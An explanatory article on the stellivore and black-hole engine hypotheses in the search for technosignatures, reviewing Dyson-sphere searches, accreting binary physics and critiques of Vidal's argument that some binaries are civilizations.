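# The Starivore and Black-Hole Engine Hypotheses in the Search for Advanced Civilizations

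## What the two hypotheses claim and the background they need

The stellivore and black-hole engine hypotheses are proposals about what a very advanced civilization might look like from a great distance. Both belong to the search for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology, whether or not they were meant as signals. Nobody has confirmed either hypothesis. Both involve extremely dense objects but otherwise have little in common, so evidence for one would not count as evidence for the other.

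In August 2009, Louis Crane and Shawn Westmoreland of Kansas State University released the black-hole engine idea in a preprint, *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?* They examined whether a civilization could make a black hole far smaller than an atom, which physicists expect to give off intense radiation, and use it to run a power plant or a starship. They concluded that this is "just on the edge of possibility", and that the unknown effects of quantum gravity could make it easier or rule it out. They also proposed looking for the radiation of other civilizations' ships, because if humans might build one someday, others might already have done so.

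Astronomers know of many double stars in which a dense, burnt-out star draws gas from an ordinary companion. Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, suggests that some of these pairs are civilizations feeding on the companion. He called such a civilization a "starivore" in his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), and in the book of the same title, which Springer published in June 2014. He liked the word's closeness to "carnivore". In *Stellivore Extraterrestrials* (2016), an article in *Acta Astronautica*, he replaced the English "star" with the Latin *stella*, and he has used "stellivore" since.

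Vidal's 2016 article defines a stellivore as "a civilization that feeds actively on stars". He estimated, crudely by his own account, that astronomers then knew of about 1,000 binaries of the right general type, and wrote that the question was still open. In the review *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) write that standard astrophysical models already explain many observations of these binaries, and that researchers still need to develop tests that would distinguish the stellivore hypothesis from those models.

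### Dyson's strategy and where it stands

Early searches for extraterrestrial intelligence mostly listened for radio messages, which works only if somebody is transmitting. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for infrared radiation as well. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he reasoned that a technologically advanced civilization would probably turn starlight into far-infrared radiation on a large scale as a by-product of using energy. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), the idea came from his thought that an intelligent civilization might have no interest in communicating.

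Nearly all the energy a civilization collects ends up as heat, whatever it is used for, and in space the only lasting way to get rid of heat is to radiate it. Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate collectors orbiting a star, not the solid shell that the popular name "Dyson sphere" suggests. Collectors at about room temperature glow in the infrared, so a star with many of them around it would look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Infrared surveys record every source above a certain brightness, so astronomers can look for such stars in catalogues compiled for other purposes.

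Many natural objects also emit infrared. IRAS, the first infrared space telescope, launched in 1983 and found about a million infrared sources. According to the popular-science site OpenMind, Dyson later concluded that the search had failed because natural sources are so abundant.

In 2024 Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examined about five million nearby stars and found seven with unexplained excess light at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. All seven are M dwarfs, the small red stars that make up most of the stars in the galaxy. Partial Dyson spheres intercepting between 7 and 17 percent of the starlight would fit the measurements. In May 2026 Vidal, Fields and colleagues still listed the seven as deserving further analysis.

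Three papers followed in July 2026. In part III of *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the stars and three similar ones, and found ordinary M dwarfs. The spectra showed no signs of youth that would point to a dusty disc left over from a star's formation, so the stars' own properties did not clearly explain the excess. In part IV, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed two of the seven candidates, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant, infrared-bright galaxy about one arcsecond from each on the sky. WISE, the survey telescope that had recorded the excess, blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds at these wavelengths, so it had added each galaxy's light to the star's. A real Dyson sphere of the inferred temperature would lie so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images.

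The remaining candidates look little better. Radio observations had already tied candidate G's excess to a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, searched older images and radio surveys for signs of contamination. They found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence in A, and marginal evidence in E, F and two of the three additional stars. Only D and the third additional star, I, showed no obvious sign of it. Webb then found contamination in D, so a clean archival result is only weak evidence against contamination.

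Zackrisson and colleagues also found an error in the original estimate of such coincidences. The chance of a suitably red galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. The 2024 team applied this chance only to the 200,000 stars detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But light from a background galaxy can itself lift a star above the detection threshold. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues do not trust that number either, because other steps in the selection would have removed many of those stars, but a large catalogue can still easily produce a handful of chance alignments.

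Searches of whole galaxies have also found no sign of advanced civilizations. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found that none needed an extra component of waste heat. To test the method's sensitivity, they added artificial waste heat to the data and recovered it down to about 4 or 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that no longer form many stars. They infer from the lack of detections, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

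These results count against large warm swarms, at least in the places searched. They provide almost no evidence about stellivores, which would shine mainly in visible light, ultraviolet and X-rays, or about attometre black holes, which would emit gamma rays. Both hypotheses use Dyson's method. Crane and Westmoreland credit him with observing that, for a speculative technology, one can ask either what humanity may build in the far future, which puts off any test indefinitely, or what somebody else may have built already, which telescopes can check.

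Vidal presents his proposal as an extension of Dyson's approach, but it changes the task considerably. The Hephaistos team looked for stars that ordinary astrophysics could not account for. Vidal instead asks astronomers to reconsider a familiar class of objects, which has many known members and working models. He therefore has to show that "civilization" explains something about these objects that the existing models do not.

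### Scales and terms

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by whether they use the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Humanity is at about 0.67 on the continuous version of the scale that Vidal, Fields and colleagues use.

The cosmologist John Barrow's 1998 scale instead ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size through genes, molecules and atoms down to the structure of space-time. A stellivore would score high on both scales, since it would take its energy from a star and organize itself in extremely dense matter.

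No carbon-based organism could survive on the surface of a neutron star, so the stellivore hypothesis supposes a post-biological civilization whose members are machines or run on some other engineered substrate. Crane and Westmoreland do not need this assumption, and much of their interest is in carrying human crews between the stars.

The last term is power density, the energy flowing through a system each second divided by the system's mass, in watts per kilogram. The Sun's power density is only about 0.0002 because the Sun is so massive, while a human body's is about 2. In *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, Vidal and Kadian (2026) propose using power density as a sign of life without assuming any particular chemistry.

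### How an accreting binary works

An accreting binary usually begins as two ordinary stars orbiting each other. The heavier star exhausts its fuel first and leaves a compact object, which can be a white dwarf (about the size of the Earth), a neutron star (about the size of a city) or a black hole. If the pair ends up close enough, the compact object can start taking gas from its companion. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) gives the typical separation as about a million kilometres, or one to two times the radius of the Sun.

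Each star in the pair has a surrounding region, called its Roche lobe, where its own gravity holds its gas. When the companion swells or the orbit shrinks until the companion fills its lobe, gas flows out through the point between the two stars. Astronomers call such a pair semi-detached. In a detached pair neither star fills its lobe, and in a contact pair both do.

The escaping gas shares the orbital motion, so it moves sideways too fast to fall straight in and settles into a disc around the compact object. Friction within the disc carries angular momentum outward, which lets the gas spiral inward. It also heats the gas, making it radiate. The inner disc is hottest, and it shines mostly in visible and ultraviolet light around a white dwarf and in X-rays around a neutron star or black hole. Some white dwarfs have magnetic fields strong enough to prevent a disc from forming, and the gas then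 follows the field lines to the surface.

How much energy the fall releases depends on how compact the object is. Vidal and Kadian use the approximation

$$\eta = \frac{GM}{c^2R}$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the gas's mass that turns into energy, $M$ and $R$ are the mass and radius of the compact object, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. For a typical white dwarf this gives about 0.02 percent. For neutron stars and black holes astronomers generally assume 10 percent. Fusing hydrogen releases 0.7 percent. So gas falling onto a neutron star yields over ten times what fusion would get from it, while on a white dwarf fusion has about thirty times more to offer than the fall.

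That difference helps explain why white dwarfs erupt. Hydrogen builds up on the surface until it ignites, and the explosion, called a nova, throws a shell of material into space but leaves the white dwarf intact. Accretion then resumes, and the cycle can repeat. On a neutron star, a similar build-up ends in a burst of X-rays, usually lasting seconds to minutes, and most of the material stays on the star. A black hole has no surface where material can build up. But some black holes and neutron stars eject part of the inflowing matter in jets, narrow beams that can approach the speed of light.

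Systems with a white dwarf are cataclysmic variables. Systems with a neutron star or a black hole are X-ray binaries, called "low-mass" if the companion is a light star and "high-mass" if it is a heavy one. In high-mass systems, the compact object often accretes gas from the companion's wind, so the Roche lobe matters less. An X-ray binary with conspicuous jets is a microquasar. Accretion in any of these groups may be persistent (fairly steady) or transient (switching on and off over weeks to decades). Vidal's full definition of a stellivore requires transient accretion.

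### Two very different kinds of black hole

In classical relativity, nothing that enters a black hole comes out. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects should nevertheless make a black hole glow like a hot body. Crane and Westmoreland describe this as particles tunnelling out through a barrier they could not cross under classical physics. Smaller holes are hotter. The radiation carries away energy and therefore mass, so a hole that takes in nothing shrinks, heats up and radiates faster until it disappears in a final burst. Nobody has observed this radiation from a real black hole. A hole with the mass of a star would be so cold that it would absorb more energy from the cosmic microwave background than it radiated.

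The black holes in Vidal's hypothesis and those in Crane and Westmoreland's therefore produce energy in unrelated ways. The table compares GRS 1915+105, a microquasar in Vidal and Kadian's sample, with a black hole that Crane and Westmoreland consider suitable for a century-long voyage.

| | GRS 1915+105 | Hole for a 100-year voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 14 Suns | About 1.8 million tonnes |
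| Radius | About 40 kilometres | About 2.7 attometres, far smaller than a proton |
| Source of energy | Gas that heats up on its way in | The hole's own mass, through Hawking radiation |
| Change over time | Grows as gas falls in | Shrinks unless something feeds it |
| Lifetime | Vastly longer than the present age of the universe | About a century |
| Status | Astronomers observe it | Nobody has observed or made one |

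Feeding matters to both hypotheses, for different reasons. The black hole in a binary goes dark when the gas runs out, because all the usable energy comes from gas that has not yet crossed the event horizon. A million-tonne black hole shines even without being fed, and new matter would only replace the mass it loses. Crane and Westmoreland do not know whether a hole that small could take in matter fast enough, so they also work out what an unfed one could do.

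Black holes are a minor part of the stellivore hypothesis. Vidal and Kadian's sample contains 19 black holes, 130 white dwarfs and 30 neutron stars.

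## Vidal's case that some binary stars are civilizations

Vidal began with black holes, arguing in *Black Holes* (2011) that an old enough civilization would want one as a source of energy, a computer, a telescope or an object of study. Astronomers already knew of 18 pairs in which a black hole draws gas from a star, and he suggested that some of them might be civilizations. He saw the black hole mainly as a technology that needs power, such as an extremely dense computer. Lefebvre and Efremov, in *Cosmic Intelligence and Black Holes*, had also proposed that black holes could be the physical basis of intelligent beings, arguing from parallels between black holes and the mind. Vidal added specific objects that astronomers could examine.

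Vidal thought that less advanced civilizations might use neutron stars or white dwarfs in the same way. In *The Beginning and the End* he developed a second argument, which starts from what living things have in common and does not depend on predicting future technology.

### Rising energy use and shrinking technology

The first argument extends two trends in human history. People use more and more energy, and their technology works on smaller and smaller things.

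For the first trend, Vidal relies on Kardashev, who assumed that energy use would grow by 1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would need the whole output of a star by about the year 5164. The Sun is the obvious supply, since it holds 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass. Removing some of that mass would also delay the Sun's swelling into a red giant, which is otherwise due to begin in about 5 billion years.

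The second trend is Barrow's. Small devices cost less to make and test than large ones, and they need less energy. Manipulating space-time, the end point of Barrow's scale, would take a great deal of mass in a small space because gravity is so weak. Vidal therefore expects a civilization at that stage to depend on black holes. Combining the two trends gives a civilization that runs on a star's energy and is as dense as a white dwarf, a neutron star or a black hole. Accreting binaries already have this arrangement, with a dense object drawing matter from a companion star.

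Neither trend is firm enough to support the argument. Vidal's later paper with Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, notes that growth in energy use has slowed to around 2 percent a year and could stop. It also cites an estimate that waste heat alone would make Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years if energy use on the planet kept growing by even 1 percent a year.

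The step from small to dense is weaker still. Barrow ranked civilizations by what they can manipulate, not by how dense they are. Physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, to probe the smallest scales anyone has reached. Computer chips fit Vidal's picture better, because they fit more computing into the same space as their parts shrank. But a chip is still ordinary solid matter, and a white dwarf is about a million times denser.

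### Life as a controlled flow of energy

The second argument begins with thermodynamics. A crystal is at equilibrium and needs no supply of energy. Some chemical mixtures oscillate for a while but stop when the ingredients run out. A living thing stays far from equilibrium because matter and energy keep flowing through it, and it expels waste and controls the flow. Vidal contrasts this with a stone, which has almost no energy flow, and with a forest fire, whose flow is large but uncontrolled.

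He then sorts binaries by the same standard. The table includes a later refinement by Vidal and Kadian, who explicitly exclude persistent accretion.

| Kind of binary | What happens | Vidal's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Detached | The stars exchange no gas | Out: like a stone |
| Contact | The stars exchange gas quickly and unstably, and often merge | Out: like a forest fire |
| Semi-detached, keeping all its mass | Gas changes hands but none leaves the pair | Out: no waste leaves |
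| Semi-detached, losing mass suddenly | A white dwarf takes on too much gas and explodes as a supernova | Out: the system destroys itself |
| Semi-detached, losing mass slowly, persistent | Gas arrives fairly steadily | Out: no sign of switching on and off |
| Semi-detached, losing mass slowly, transient | Gas arrives intermittently, and novae or jets remove some matter | Candidate |

The last distinction removes many systems. About two thirds of accreting neutron stars and black holes are persistent, according to a survey that Vidal and Kadian cite. They also exclude nova-like variables, in which a white dwarf accretes steadily. They concede that some systems may look persistent only because astronomers have not watched them for long enough. Their sample does not strictly follow the rule, since its "transient" black holes include Cygnus X-1, a persistent X-ray source known since the 1960s.

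Vidal suggests that the switching could work by tilting the field of a strongly magnetic white dwarf, which would change how much gas reaches it along the field lines. In *The Beginning and the End*, he interprets one model of such a system as giving a low gas supply with no tilt, a high supply at 45 degrees and none at 90. He also cites the finding that white dwarf systems with similar masses and orbits can differ in accretion rate by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

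Intermittent feeding is a poor test of control, however, because many well-controlled systems are steady. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature, and power grid operators try to prevent interruptions. Vidal and Kadian also count steadiness as a sign of life when they discuss homeostasis, the ability to keep internal conditions stable. Their example is the layer where gas settles onto a white dwarf. The layer's temperature can stay the same while the system's brightness changes enormously. If both switching and steadiness support the hypothesis, neither can count against it. Better evidence would be a binary that corrected a disturbance in its gas supply in a way that the physics of the gas could not explain.

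Simple objects can also meet parts of the thermodynamic test. A candle has a power density of about 100 watts per kilogram, higher than that of any binary in Vidal and Kadian's sample, and they accept that a high value is not enough. A geyser is a harder case because it regulates itself. Underground water heats up until steam throws it out, and then the chamber refills. Vidal and Kadian reply that a geyser transforms no energy, but it turns heat into motion. They also say that binaries erupt less predictably, but unpredictability is not a sign of intelligence. Finally, they argue that a living system should have many feedback loops. Many interacting loops would be a real difference, but nobody has yet shown that a binary has loops of the kind that life uses to control itself.

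### The comparison with Miller's living systems

Vidal agrees that thermodynamics alone cannot identify life, so he turns to James Grier Miller's *Living Systems* (1978). Miller studied living systems from cells to societies and looked for functions that all of them perform. The version of his list that Vidal uses in 2016 has 20 of these functions, called subsystems. Two handle matter, energy and information together, eight handle matter and energy, and ten handle information. Vidal matches six subsystems to accreting binaries.

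| Subsystem | Its job in a living system | What Vidal points to |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Holds the system together and controls what enters | White dwarf atmospheres, neutron star crusts, black hole horizons |
| Ingestor | Brings in matter and energy | Accretion through discs, along field lines or from stellar winds |
| Converter | Turns inputs into more useful forms | Novae eject material with a different composition from the gas that arrived |
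| Extruder | Expels products and waste | Novae and jets |
| Motor | Moves the system or its parts | Some compact objects cross the galaxy at high speed |
| Timer | Gives the system information about time | Some fast-spinning pulsars keep time about as well as atomic clocks |

The earlier table in *The Beginning and the End* had ten entries. One was a reproducer, which depended on black holes making new universes, and Vidal marked two others as unclear. The shorter list is more careful, but most of its entries are easy to satisfy. Stars and geysers both have boundaries, and anything that gains and loses matter, as a geyser does, has something like an ingestor and an extruder.

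Vidal bases his case for the converter on a more specific observation, that material from novae contains more heavy elements than the accreted gas could supply. He suggests that the gas did work inside the white dwarf and that the heavy elements are waste. But he acknowledges in the book that the gas may simply have mixed with the white dwarf's own material.

The last two entries, the motor and the timer, fit badly. One of Vidal's examples of a motor, the neutron star IGR J1104-6103, is a runaway pulsar with no known companion to feed on. Miller used "timer" to mean something that coordinates a system's own activities. Vidal points out that a traveller who observed four or more pulsars could use them to navigate the galaxy, perhaps to within 10 metres, but this would not show that a pulsar uses its pulses to coordinate its own activities.

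The six functions also come from different objects. Vidal raises this objection himself and answers with an analogy. A butterfly that lives for one day could learn more about human life by watching hundreds of people of different ages than by following one person. Watching many people works because they all belong to one species, but the comparison was supposed to help establish whether these binaries belong to a similar group.

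### Three possible origins

Vidal considers three ways stellivores could have arisen. The first is the power station, in which a civilization finds a natural binary and takes energy from it, as people build hydroelectric plants at waterfalls. The second is a separate path, in which life begins at the scale of a star without any organic stage. The third is the developmental path, in which life begins on a planet like Earth and gradually turns into a stellivore.

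Vidal prefers the third possibility, the developmental path. If the system is a power station, he asks where the inhabitants are and how they receive the energy. The separate path would require complex life to organize itself directly at very high energies, which he thinks does not fit the usual course of cosmic evolution. The developmental path fits his two trends, and other civilizations could be a billion or more years older than humanity, which would have given them time to follow it.

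In Vidal's scenario, people first cover the Earth with solar panels. When that no longer provides enough energy, they move the planet closer to the Sun. The heat forces them to replace their organic bodies with ones that can tolerate it. Eventually they begin drawing gas from the Sun. *The Beginning and the End* continues the scenario until the Earth is as dense as a white dwarf and its inhabitants leave the exhausted Sun for another star.

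The Earth would need about 260,000 times its present mass to match an average white dwarf in Vidal and Kadian's sample. Vidal replies that a civilization billions of years old could have consumed several stars. That is enough time, since collecting a white dwarf's mass at the sample's average accretion rate would take about 140 million years if none of it escaped. A bigger problem is that a ball of hydrogen with about 8 percent of the Sun's mass begins fusing and becomes an ordinary star. The engineers would have to prevent this or burn the hydrogen as it arrived, and Vidal does not explain how.

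The power station looks more plausible than Vidal allows. It can use a white dwarf or neutron star that formed naturally, and transferring the energy need not be difficult, because collectors at a safe distance could catch the light that the hot gas already gives off. This would be close to Dyson's original idea, and the collectors' waste heat would give astronomers something definite to look for.

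### Hot, dense places or cold ones

The developmental path leads to a post-biological civilization. *The Beginning and the End* defends this possibility by comparing life with computers, whose physical basis has changed five times since their invention. Vidal concludes that what a system does matters more than what it is made of. He also cites 2012 research that identified a new type of chemical bond in very strong magnetic fields, which suggests that some molecules could hold together near a magnetic white dwarf, though such molecules are still far from a working machine.

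Like Vidal, the futurist John Smart expects civilizations to move towards extreme density. In Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Vidal describes it, their technology becomes so small and efficient that they end up inside black holes, which is why nobody sees them. Vidal accepts the trend towards density, but his own hypothesis requires civilizations that remain visible.

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, argue for the opposite destination. They expect civilizations devoted to computing to seek cold places, which they place in the outer parts of the galaxy. The physical reason comes from a principle that Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

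$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. At 10 million K it is about $9.6 \times 10^{-17}$ joules, or 3.3 million times as much. A neutron star's surface would need to be roughly that hot to radiate the average power in Vidal and Kadian's sample. White dwarfs are much cooler, but even at 20,000 K each erasure would cost nearly 7,000 times as much as at 3 K.

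The extra energy from accretion does not make up for this. Gas falling onto a neutron star releases about 14 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen fusion, but a civilization that fused the hydrogen and computed at 3 K could still erase over 200,000 times as many bits per kilogram.

Vidal cites Ćirković and Bradbury but does not answer this point. He uses Landauer's principle himself, to argue that even a very efficient civilization would give off some heat. His closest reply, in both the 2011 paper and the book, is that human technology has become more efficient while using more energy overall, and that efficiency matters less when energy is plentiful. He sees no reason for a civilization to go on a "drastic energy diet" while billions of stars are shining. This might explain why a civilization would tolerate waste, but not why it would choose a place where erasing each bit takes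 millions of times more energy.

A better defence is that hot, compact objects can compute faster. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit rises only in proportion to temperature, so each square metre of a hot surface can support far more erasures per second. Radiating the Sun's entire output at 3 K would take a sphere a little over a quarter of a light-year in radius. A signal would need about half a year to cross it, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a white dwarf. Vidal makes a related objection to Dyson spheres, that they have to move energy over long distances before using it.

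A civilization that wanted speed might therefore accept some heat, but it would not need anything as hot as a neutron star. At 30 K the sphere would shrink to about one light-day in radius, and erasing a bit would still take over 300,000 times less energy than at 10 million K. Temperature would matter less for computers that rarely erased anything, though Vidal cites an argument that a conscious system must eventually erase some of its memories.

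A black hole with the mass of a star is colder than empty space, so it could in principle absorb waste heat better. Its surroundings are hot only because of infalling gas. A civilization that wanted a cold, dense place would therefore do better with a black hole that was not taking in gas, but Vidal's criteria exclude those.

### From Earth's future to a stellivore

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* places stellivores among the possible futures of technology by comparing how much energy a civilization uses with the size of the region it can draw on. Its "luminosity limit" is meant to be the most energy that a civilization could collect as starlight within a given radius. All ten of the paper's scenarios for Earth's next thousand years fall below this limit, and only one uses more energy than a Type I civilization. Stellivores could exceed the limit because they use a star's matter as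 well as its light.

The paper describes two routes. On the early route, growing demand for computing heats the Earth until it becomes a fusion-powered world without a biosphere. The civilization then takes matter from the Sun, moves to another star when the Sun runs out, and repeats the process. This would require nearly complete unification and the sacrifice of life on Earth. On the late route, the civilization first spreads through the galaxy and keeps copies of itself around many stars before it tries to feed on one. The paper compares the early route to hunting and gathering and the late route to farming. It leaves open whether any version of the late route could start from Earth.

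*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* almost certainly lists energy figures for stellivores that are a thousand times too high. For an average accreting neutron star, it gives $2.8 \times 10^{40}$ joules a year, while Vidal and Kadian's data imply about $2.8 \times 10^{37}$. The figures for white dwarfs and black holes are off by about the same factor, which suggests a unit conversion error. The paper puts "travelling" stellivores, which move from star to star, above the luminosity limit if they have neutron stars or black holes. With the corrected figures, all travelling stellivores fall below the limit.

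Stellivores that stay with one star are still above the limit, but so is the Sun. The paper drew the limit by fitting a line between a planet and the whole universe, and at the size of a binary that line is far below the output of a single star. It is more useful to compare accretion directly with a star's output. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin once asked Vidal whether a Dyson sphere wouldn't collect more energy than accretion, and Vidal left the calculation open. With the corrected figures, accretion onto an average white dwarf in the sample releases about 20 times the Sun's output, and accretion onto an average neutron star about 2,300 times.

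A civilization on a white dwarf would get energy faster by consuming a star like the Sun than by collecting its light, but it would get less in total unless it also fused the gas. The Sun will turn about 0.07 percent of its mass into light during its 10 billion years as an ordinary star, while gas falling onto a white dwarf releases 0.02 percent of its mass as energy.

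## Whether ordinary astrophysics explains the same binaries

To support the stellivore hypothesis, Vidal and Kadian calculated the power density of each of their 179 compact objects from published masses and accretion rates. The white dwarfs averaged 0.14 watts per kilogram, the neutron stars 0.32 and the black holes 0.41, compared with 0.0002 for the Sun and about 2 for a human body. They treat the result as a reason to look for other signs of life in the same binaries.

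### What the power density figures show

The calculation multiplies the gas supply by the energy each kilogram releases and divides by the mass of the compact object:

$$\text{power density} = \frac{\eta \dot{M} c^2}{M}$$

where $\dot{M}$ is the mass of gas arriving each second. The white dwarf in SS Cygni has a mass of $1.61 \times 10^{30}$ kilograms and receives about $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ kilograms a second. If all of this gas eventually fuses, $\eta$ is 0.007 and the power density is 0.086 watts per kilogram. If only the energy of the fall counts, $\eta$ is about 0.00023 and the power density is about 0.003.

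Vidal and Kadian use the fusion figure for all 130 white dwarfs. If only gravitational energy is counted, their average drops from 0.14 to 0.005, which is closer to what astronomers observe. Dubus, Otulakowska-Hypka and Lasota (2018), in *Testing the disk instability model of cataclysmic variables*, calculated the accretion rates from the light of the discs, which comes from falling gas. Novae release some fusion energy, but they also blow unburnt hydrogen into space.

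The averages also depend heavily on a few extreme objects, as the medians from the same tables show. Dwarf novae, the largest group, are white dwarf binaries whose discs brighten at intervals of weeks to decades.

| Group | Number | Mean (W/kg) | Median (W/kg) | Candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf novae | 110 | 0.08 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Nova-like variables, which accrete steadily | 20 | 0.52 | 0.25 | No |
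| Neutron stars | 30 | 0.32 | 0.10 | Only the transient ones |
| Black holes in binaries | 19 | 0.41 | 0.02 | Only the transient ones |
| Supermassive black holes | 16 | 0.48 | 0.14 | No |

The medians do not show the rise in power density from white dwarfs to neutron stars to black holes that Vidal and Kadian suggest. The median for all 130 white dwarfs is about the same as the median for the black holes. Such a rise would fit the idea that denser civilizations are more advanced.

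The sample includes persistent sources other than Cygnus X-1, some with very high scores. The black hole data come from *Revisiting a fundamental test of the disc instability model for X-ray binaries* (Coriat, Fender and Dubus, 2012), which also classifies LMC X-1 and LMC X-3 as persistent. Without those two and Cygnus X-1, the black hole average falls to 0.26, and most of what remains comes from GRS 1915+105. Two persistent neutron stars, GX 17+2 and Cygnus X-2, supply over 60 percent of the neutron star total, and without them the average falls to 0.13. The same paper lists six of the other neutron stars as persistent.

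Vidal and Kadian compared their candidates with other accreting objects. Young stars still gathering gas scored clearly lower. But supermassive black holes scored higher than any candidate group, and the average score of the nova-like variables was nearly seven times that of the dwarf novae. Vidal and Kadian acknowledge that both groups score high, so they turn to other evidence.

There is a physical reason why such different objects have similar scores. Light from the hot gas pushes outward on gas that is still falling in. At a brightness called the Eddington limit, this push balances gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, and gravity is proportional to the object's mass, so the limit per kilogram is the same for a small object as for a large one. For hydrogen it is

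$$\frac{L}{M} = \frac{4\pi G m_p c}{\sigma_T} \approx 6.3\ \text{W/kg}$$

where $L$ is the luminosity, $m_p$ the mass of a proton and $\sigma_T$ a measure of how strongly an electron scatters light. Some objects exceed the limit, because gas need not fall in evenly from all sides. For most accreting objects, though, power density mainly records how fast they are feeding compared with the fastest rate they could sustain. The black holes in binaries average about 7 percent of the limit and the supermassive ones about 8 percent, although the supermassive ones are over 5 million times heavier. A human body gets its 2 watts per kilogram from chemistry, so its similar score looks like a coincidence.

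The measure would also miss Earth, the only planet known to be inhabited. Vidal and Kadian use the sunlight Earth intercepts to calculate a power density of $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per kilogram for the whole planet, about 7,000 times lower than the Sun's. They point out that counting only the mass of the biosphere would give a higher value. A distant observer could not make that correction without already knowing that the biosphere existed.

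### Why accretion switches on and off

The strongest sign of control that Vidal cites is that accretion in some binaries starts and stops. Astrophysicists explain this with the disc instability model. When the disc is cool, its hydrogen is neutral and gas drains inward more slowly than the companion supplies it, so the disc fills up and warms. Near 10,000 K the hydrogen becomes ionized, which makes the gas much better at trapping heat. The disc then heats further, and gas pours onto the compact object faster than new gas arrives. Once enough gas has drained away, the disc cools and starts to fill again.

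A disc can avoid this cycle if gas arrives fast enough to keep all of it hot. Larger discs need a faster supply, and binaries with longer orbits have larger discs. For white dwarfs, Dubus and colleagues put the threshold at roughly

$$\dot{M}_{\text{crit}} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13}\, P^{1.6}\ \text{kg/s}$$

where $P$ is the orbital period in hours. SS Cygni's period is about 6.6 hours, so it would need some $7 \times 10^{14}$ kilograms a second to accrete steadily. It receives about a third of that, and it does erupt repeatedly.

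SS Cygni once looked like a serious problem for the model. A distance measured with the Hubble Space Telescope implied a brightness, and therefore a gas supply, high enough to keep the system steady. A radio measurement in 2013 put it closer to Earth, which lowered the estimated supply, and the Gaia satellite later confirmed the new distance.

Dubus and colleagues then tested about 130 white dwarf binaries, using Gaia distances and at least five years of observations for each dwarf nova. All the dwarf novae fell in the unstable region or close enough for measurement errors to explain the difference. The nova-like variables fell in the stable region, with one clear exception, AE Aquarii. Its rapidly spinning white dwarf flings gas out of the system, so estimates based on the disc's light are probably too low for the amount of gas being supplied.

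Coriat and colleagues ran the same test on 52 binaries with neutron stars or black holes. In these systems, X-rays from the centre help keep the outer disc hot, which lowers the threshold. The model separated persistent neutron stars from transient ones very well, except for Cygnus X-2, which the team suggests may be a transient in the middle of an outburst lasting 80 years or more. The model fits the black holes less well. Two sources that seem persistent receive less than a tenth of the gas the model requires, although astronomers discovered them too recently to be sure they have always been active. The model also does not explain some details of outbursts, such as plateaus and sudden rebrightenings.

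Even with these gaps, the model predicts fairly reliably which binaries will switch on and off from only the gas supply and the size of the disc. Neither team was testing the stellivore hypothesis, but their results remove much of the reason to interpret the switching as deliberate control. A civilization could still be adjusting the gas supply, but the switching would not be evidence of it.

The model also creates a difficulty for how Vidal and Kadian choose candidates, because they look for high power density but require transient accretion. For a disc of a given size, accretion is transient when the supply is low, and a low supply means a low power density. The two criteria therefore tend to select different binaries, which helps explain why the excluded nova-like variables score so well.

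The model does not apply to strongly magnetic white dwarfs without discs. Vidal suggested that tilting the magnetic field of these stars could control accretion. Dubus and colleagues left them out, and so did Vidal and Kadian, so neither dataset tests this suggestion.

### Other possible signs of life

Most astrophysicists attribute the heavy elements in novae to mixing with the white dwarf's own material. Vidal and Kadian rule out the nova itself as the source because it is not hot enough to make them. *X-Ray Binaries as Candidate Technosignatures* (Vidal, 2025) lists the extra carbon, nitrogen and oxygen from carbon-oxygen white dwarfs as possible waste from a civilization. Mixing would produce the same excess, since burning hydrogen turns some of the carbon into nitrogen.

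One of Vidal and Kadian's own examples favours mixing. They cite a 2026 study by Bradley Schaefer, which found that the recurrent nova T Pyxidis ejects over 11 times as much mass as it accretes and so will not become a supernova. Vidal and Kadian take this as consistent with a system that preserves itself. But most of the ejected mass must come from the white dwarf, which is therefore losing mass overall. This loss fits mixing well and would be strange if the white dwarf were feeding.

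Vidal and Kadian also see signs of stored reserves on neutron stars. Sometimes a second burst of X-rays follows the first within minutes, too soon for fresh gas to fuel it, so some fuel must have survived the first burst. On most sources, bursts also become rarer as gas arrives faster. Vidal and Kadian suggest that the storage may be controlled, but they also cite astrophysicists who propose that fuel burns slowly between bursts, which would leave less to explode.

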